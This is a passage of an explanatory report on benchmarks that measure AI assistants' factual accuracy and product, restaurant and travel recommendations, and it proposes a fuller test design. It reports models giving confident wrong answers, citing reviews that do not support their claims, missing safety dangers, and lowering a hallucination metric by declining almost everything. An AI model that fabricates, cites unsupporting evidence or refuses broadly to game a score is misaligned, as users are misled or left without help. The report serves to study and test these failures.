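The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 36 models 6,000 short factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The models could not search, and the prompt told them to answer only if they were confident. The score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

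A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, and declined or partly right answers count as zero. The bold and cautious assistants would therefore tie at 60.

Even this mild penalty changed the ranking in 2025. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but answered so many other questions wrongly that its score was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of only 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

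Models have improved greatly since then. As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It scores 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* says that scores from v1.1 and the earlier version are not directly comparable. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it.

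Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 minus 67). With a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, its score would be about 31. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A model with that rate could match Fable's 31 by answering about 41% of the questions correctly and declining nearly all the rest. The leading model may therefore not be the best choice when mistakes do serious harm.

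The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, not the share of its answers that are wrong. The bold assistant's rate would be 100% because it never declined, even though eight of its ten restaurants were real. A model can get a low rate by declining almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

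Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall Intelligence Index and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%. The bold assistant would get 8 of those 15 points and the cautious one 11, although they tie on the main AA-Omniscience score.

Each question has one right answer and usually names its subject. The test therefore measures how well a model declines to state facts it doesn't know. It can't measure what a model does when it has to choose a restaurant itself, whether the choice suits the user, or how much a search would help.

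### Products and expert criteria

In *ShoppingComp*, Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested choices among real products with web search available. They compiled 145 shopping questions with help from 35 experts, and 48 of the questions contained a safety trap. In one question, a shopper needed a monitor that suited a desk 60 cm deep and could connect to a games console, a PC and a laptop. Human checkers compared candidate products with written criteria and listed those that met every criterion.

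Only 13.5% of the products GPT-5.2 named were on the checkers' lists, and it found 26.0% of the listed products. For human experts, the figures were 38.5% and 24.6%. Most of the experts' choices were missing from the lists, so the lists probably left out some good products and these figures probably understate how well both GPT-5.2 and the experts did. When a language model judged each product directly against the criteria, GPT-5.2's choices met 52% of the criteria on average and the experts' met 68%.

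With search, GPT-5.2 found 26.0% of the listed products, up from 16.0% without it, but its suggestions were hardly more likely to be on the lists. The safety results were worse. One question was about choosing a microwave for someone who uses stainless-steel pans, which can cause electrical arcing inside it. GPT-5.2 handled such dangers properly 35% of the time, compared with 77% for the experts.

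ShoppingComp's scores don't distinguish an invented monitor from a real one with the wrong ports, and give no credit for expressing uncertainty where it's warranted. The instructions for judging products fixed the date at 12 August 2025, so the test can't show whether a product is still being sold.

### Where product advice goes wrong

A developer can't tell from a low score what to fix. Hallak and colleagues list 19 possible failures, grouped into six stages: extracting facts from the request, attributing beliefs to the user, setting requirements and preferences, listing candidates, filtering them and ranking them. For example, if a parent asks for a car with six seats, a model might extract this correctly but then set the requirement at five or more. Fixing that error takes different work from teaching the model about more cars.

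Lack of evidence was the main obstacle in the car audit described earlier. The audit confirmed 34 bad answers but left most of the 3,129 answers unsettled, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 89%. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model gave half of the confirmed bad answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave none of them, but more than 80% of their answers remained unsettled.

Headphones were much easier to check. The researchers looked only at whether each recommended pair had the connection the user had asked for, such as Bluetooth. Manufacturers' information confirmed this for 795 of 924 answers and contradicted none. The share of advice that testers can confirm or refute therefore depends heavily on which feature they check.

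An AI assistant did the checking in both audits, without independent human labels, and the researchers haven't validated their automatic detector for the 19 failures. The framework can therefore help a developer look for these failures, but it can't yet show how common each one is.

The results also support checking each recommended item instead of comparing it with a list of approved answers. The models' choices matched a product named in the Reddit replies to the same request only 15% to 27% of the time. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since one adviser may care more about space and another about price.

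### Travel advice and its evidence

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *TRACE* whether the reviews cited in travel recommendations support them. They had GPT-5.4-mini write 10,000 conversations about 2,400 Yelp venues in eight American cities, then tested 14 systems, from simple keyword search to language models. The quotations matched the cited reviews almost perfectly. But when another program scored whether the reviews supported the systems' claims, the language models got only 0.03 to 0.05 out of 1, and the simpler systems got 0.11 to 0.19. For example, an assistant could call the Old Mill safe for a guest with coeliac disease and cite a real review that only praises the view.

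Those scores may be too harsh, because the program can miss support that a person would see. Human ratings of the citations correlated fairly well with the quotation scores (0.80), though the five raters often disagreed with one another.

In TRACE, GPT-5.4-mini ranked the intended venue first 53% of the time when given eight candidates. This fell to 13% when the candidates were all the venues of the same type in the city, usually 50 to 100. GPT-5.4-mini may have had an advantage because it wrote the conversations. Two models from other companies scored about 48% with eight venues, on a smaller sample. Every venue came from a fixed list with no live data, so TRACE can't measure how often assistants invent places or recommend closed ones.

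*ATLAS-Bench* (2026), a test of local search, accepts a recommendation if it meets every firm requirement and openly mentions any preference that it doesn't meet or that the assistant can't confirm. A recommendation fails if its evidence is made up or comes from another venue, so the test partly checks the claim about the venue's identity. An empty answer scores zero when the assistant should have answered, so declining every request is a poor strategy.

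However, a recommendation also fails if the evidence doesn't show that a firm requirement is met, even when the assistant admits this. The careful answer about the Old Mill, which told the visitor to call about Mondays and the coeliac guest, would therefore fail. It would still be more useful than no answer, since one phone call could settle both questions.

### A fuller test

A test of recommendations should draw its items from complete records, because a tester who works from memory will mostly think of famous ones. The tester could pick restaurants at random from a business register, surgeons from a medical register and papers from a catalogue, then sort them by how often the web mentions them. For each item, the tester would write a request that the item satisfies, without naming it. Recommending any other item that fits the request would also count as correct.

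The test would have 900 requests, 50 for each combination of six kinds of item and three levels of rarity. It should also include another 100 requests that have no right answer, such as a request for a hand surgeon in a town that has none. PhantomBench and HalluLens don't cover this case.

The tester should make each request twice on the same day, once with search on and once with it off. Comparing the two recommendations would show how much searching helps, and the tester could read the search log to see whether the assistant made the checks it reports.

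Each claim then needs its own verdict:

| Claim | How to check it | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An official record, then a phone call | People who would know it say there is no such item |
| Currency | A call in the week the user would act | It has closed, sold out or been cancelled |
| Identity | Compare the name, address and description | The description belongs to something else |
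| Detail | Ask the business or read the maker's specifications | A stated time, price or feature is wrong |
| Fit | Compare it with the request, and ask similar users about matters of taste | It breaks a firm requirement or suits those users badly |

If a restaurant doesn't exist, the tester should record one false existence claim and leave the other four claims blank, so that one invented restaurant doesn't count as five errors. Claims that the tester can't confirm or refute need a separate category.

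For each kind of item and each level of rarity, the tester should report both coverage, the share of requests for which the assistant names an item, and error, the share of those items that are false. Suppose an assistant names a restaurant for 95% of the requests based on well-known places, and 2% of those restaurants are false. For obscure places, it names one for 40% of requests, and 3% are false. The error rates are nearly the same, but most users who need an obscure place get no recommendation. The tester should also report how often the assistant names an obscure item, since it could otherwise do well by always suggesting famous ones.

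Testers should score hedges item by item. Suppose an assistant names 100 restaurants, 90 of them real, and hedges 20, including eight of the ten invented ones. If users phone every hedged restaurant before going, the recommendations are worth 780, using the values from the distant restaurant example. They would be worth 500 with no hedges and 700 with a hedge on every restaurant. Real users may not phone, so testers should also show the answers to a sample of people and ask what they would check before setting out. If an assistant gives percentages, testers can add a Brier score for each type of claim.

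People should also check a sample of the matching program's decisions, since the catalogue audit showed how much the choice of matcher can change the result. The sample has to include items that the program accepted as well as items that it rejected. The tester can then correct the overall rate:

true share missing = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the program flags 12% of all items, including 5% of the real ones and 90% of the missing ones, the true share of missing items is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%.

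Finally, testers should check the outcome of some recommendations by visiting the restaurant, ordering the product or reading the paper. They should choose the recommendations at random within each group, because a sample of convenient places would leave out the remote ones where failures matter most. The sample should also be fairly large. If testers find no failures in 60 checks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 checks with no failures.

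### What makes such a test difficult

A correct answer can become wrong within a week. *RealWorldShop* (2026) avoids this problem by using a fixed inventory of 3.28 million real products. Testers can use it to check prices and features, but not whether a shop still sells the product. Pitenin instead collected all the answers for his Bali study within seven days, following a plan registered in advance. A recommendation test should do the same and save the evidence with its date. Some restaurants will close without warning after the assistant answers, so the tester also needs to know how often a careful person with the same information would be wrong.

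Each new round would need new requests, which would also make it harder for developers to train models on the test. Such training doesn't seem to have been a serious problem for AA-Omniscience, where 86 models did about as well on the public questions as on the private ones.

Items that leave no trace online, such as a village restaurant with no web page, are harder to deal with. Even large amounts of web data can leave a question open. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a program that used fixed rules to check the websites of 330 online shops. In four of its categories, it couldn't decide 41% of the checks, mostly because it couldn't read the page.

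Leaving out recommendations that testers can neither confirm nor disprove would make assistants look better than they are, because an invented village restaurant is among the hardest items to disprove. If testers confirm 60 of 100 obscure restaurants, disprove ten and can't settle 30, they should report that between 10% and 40% are false. A call to the village hall or a local guide could narrow that range with less effort than another web search.

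Model judges are much cheaper than people, but their scores can vary a lot. In Tou and colleagues' test, the judge's answers matched people's on 84% of product questions. The products GPT-5 recommended met about 49% of the criteria according to two judges, but 37% according to a third. All three judges ranked the tested models in the same order, so model judges may be good enough to compare assistants, but they are too imprecise to measure a fabrication rate of 1% or 2%.

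The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. When Hallak and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose between two cars and then swapped their order, it chose the first-listed car both times in 26% of the trials. A tester should therefore present each comparison in both orders. When the judge checks whether a recommended item exists, it should have to cite a record, since it may otherwise share the assistant's error and accept an invented restaurant as real.

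Two papers show good ways to test the judges themselves. *PACEShop* (2026) plants known defects in sound shopping answers, then checks whether a judge can identify and locate them. *EComAgentBench* (2026) checks for both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. If an assistant finds the exact target product, the answer is right by definition, so a judge that rejects it has made a mistake. This happened at most once for each of the seven models tested. To look for wrong acceptances, the paper took 17 products other than the target that the judge had accepted for GPT-5.4, checked them against the catalogue, and confirmed the results by hand.

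Visits and purchases are likely to be the most expensive part of testing. If a phone call takes five minutes, 300 calls take 25 hours. If a visit costs $50 on average, 300 visits cost $15,000, and the remote places will cost far more. A tester with less money could phone about a large random sample and visit a small random part of it to learn how often the calls give the wrong answer. Testers can often return products, but they shouldn't book an appointment with a surgeon as a test, because a patient may need the slot. Calling the practice to ask whether the surgeon treats the condition would answer most of the question.
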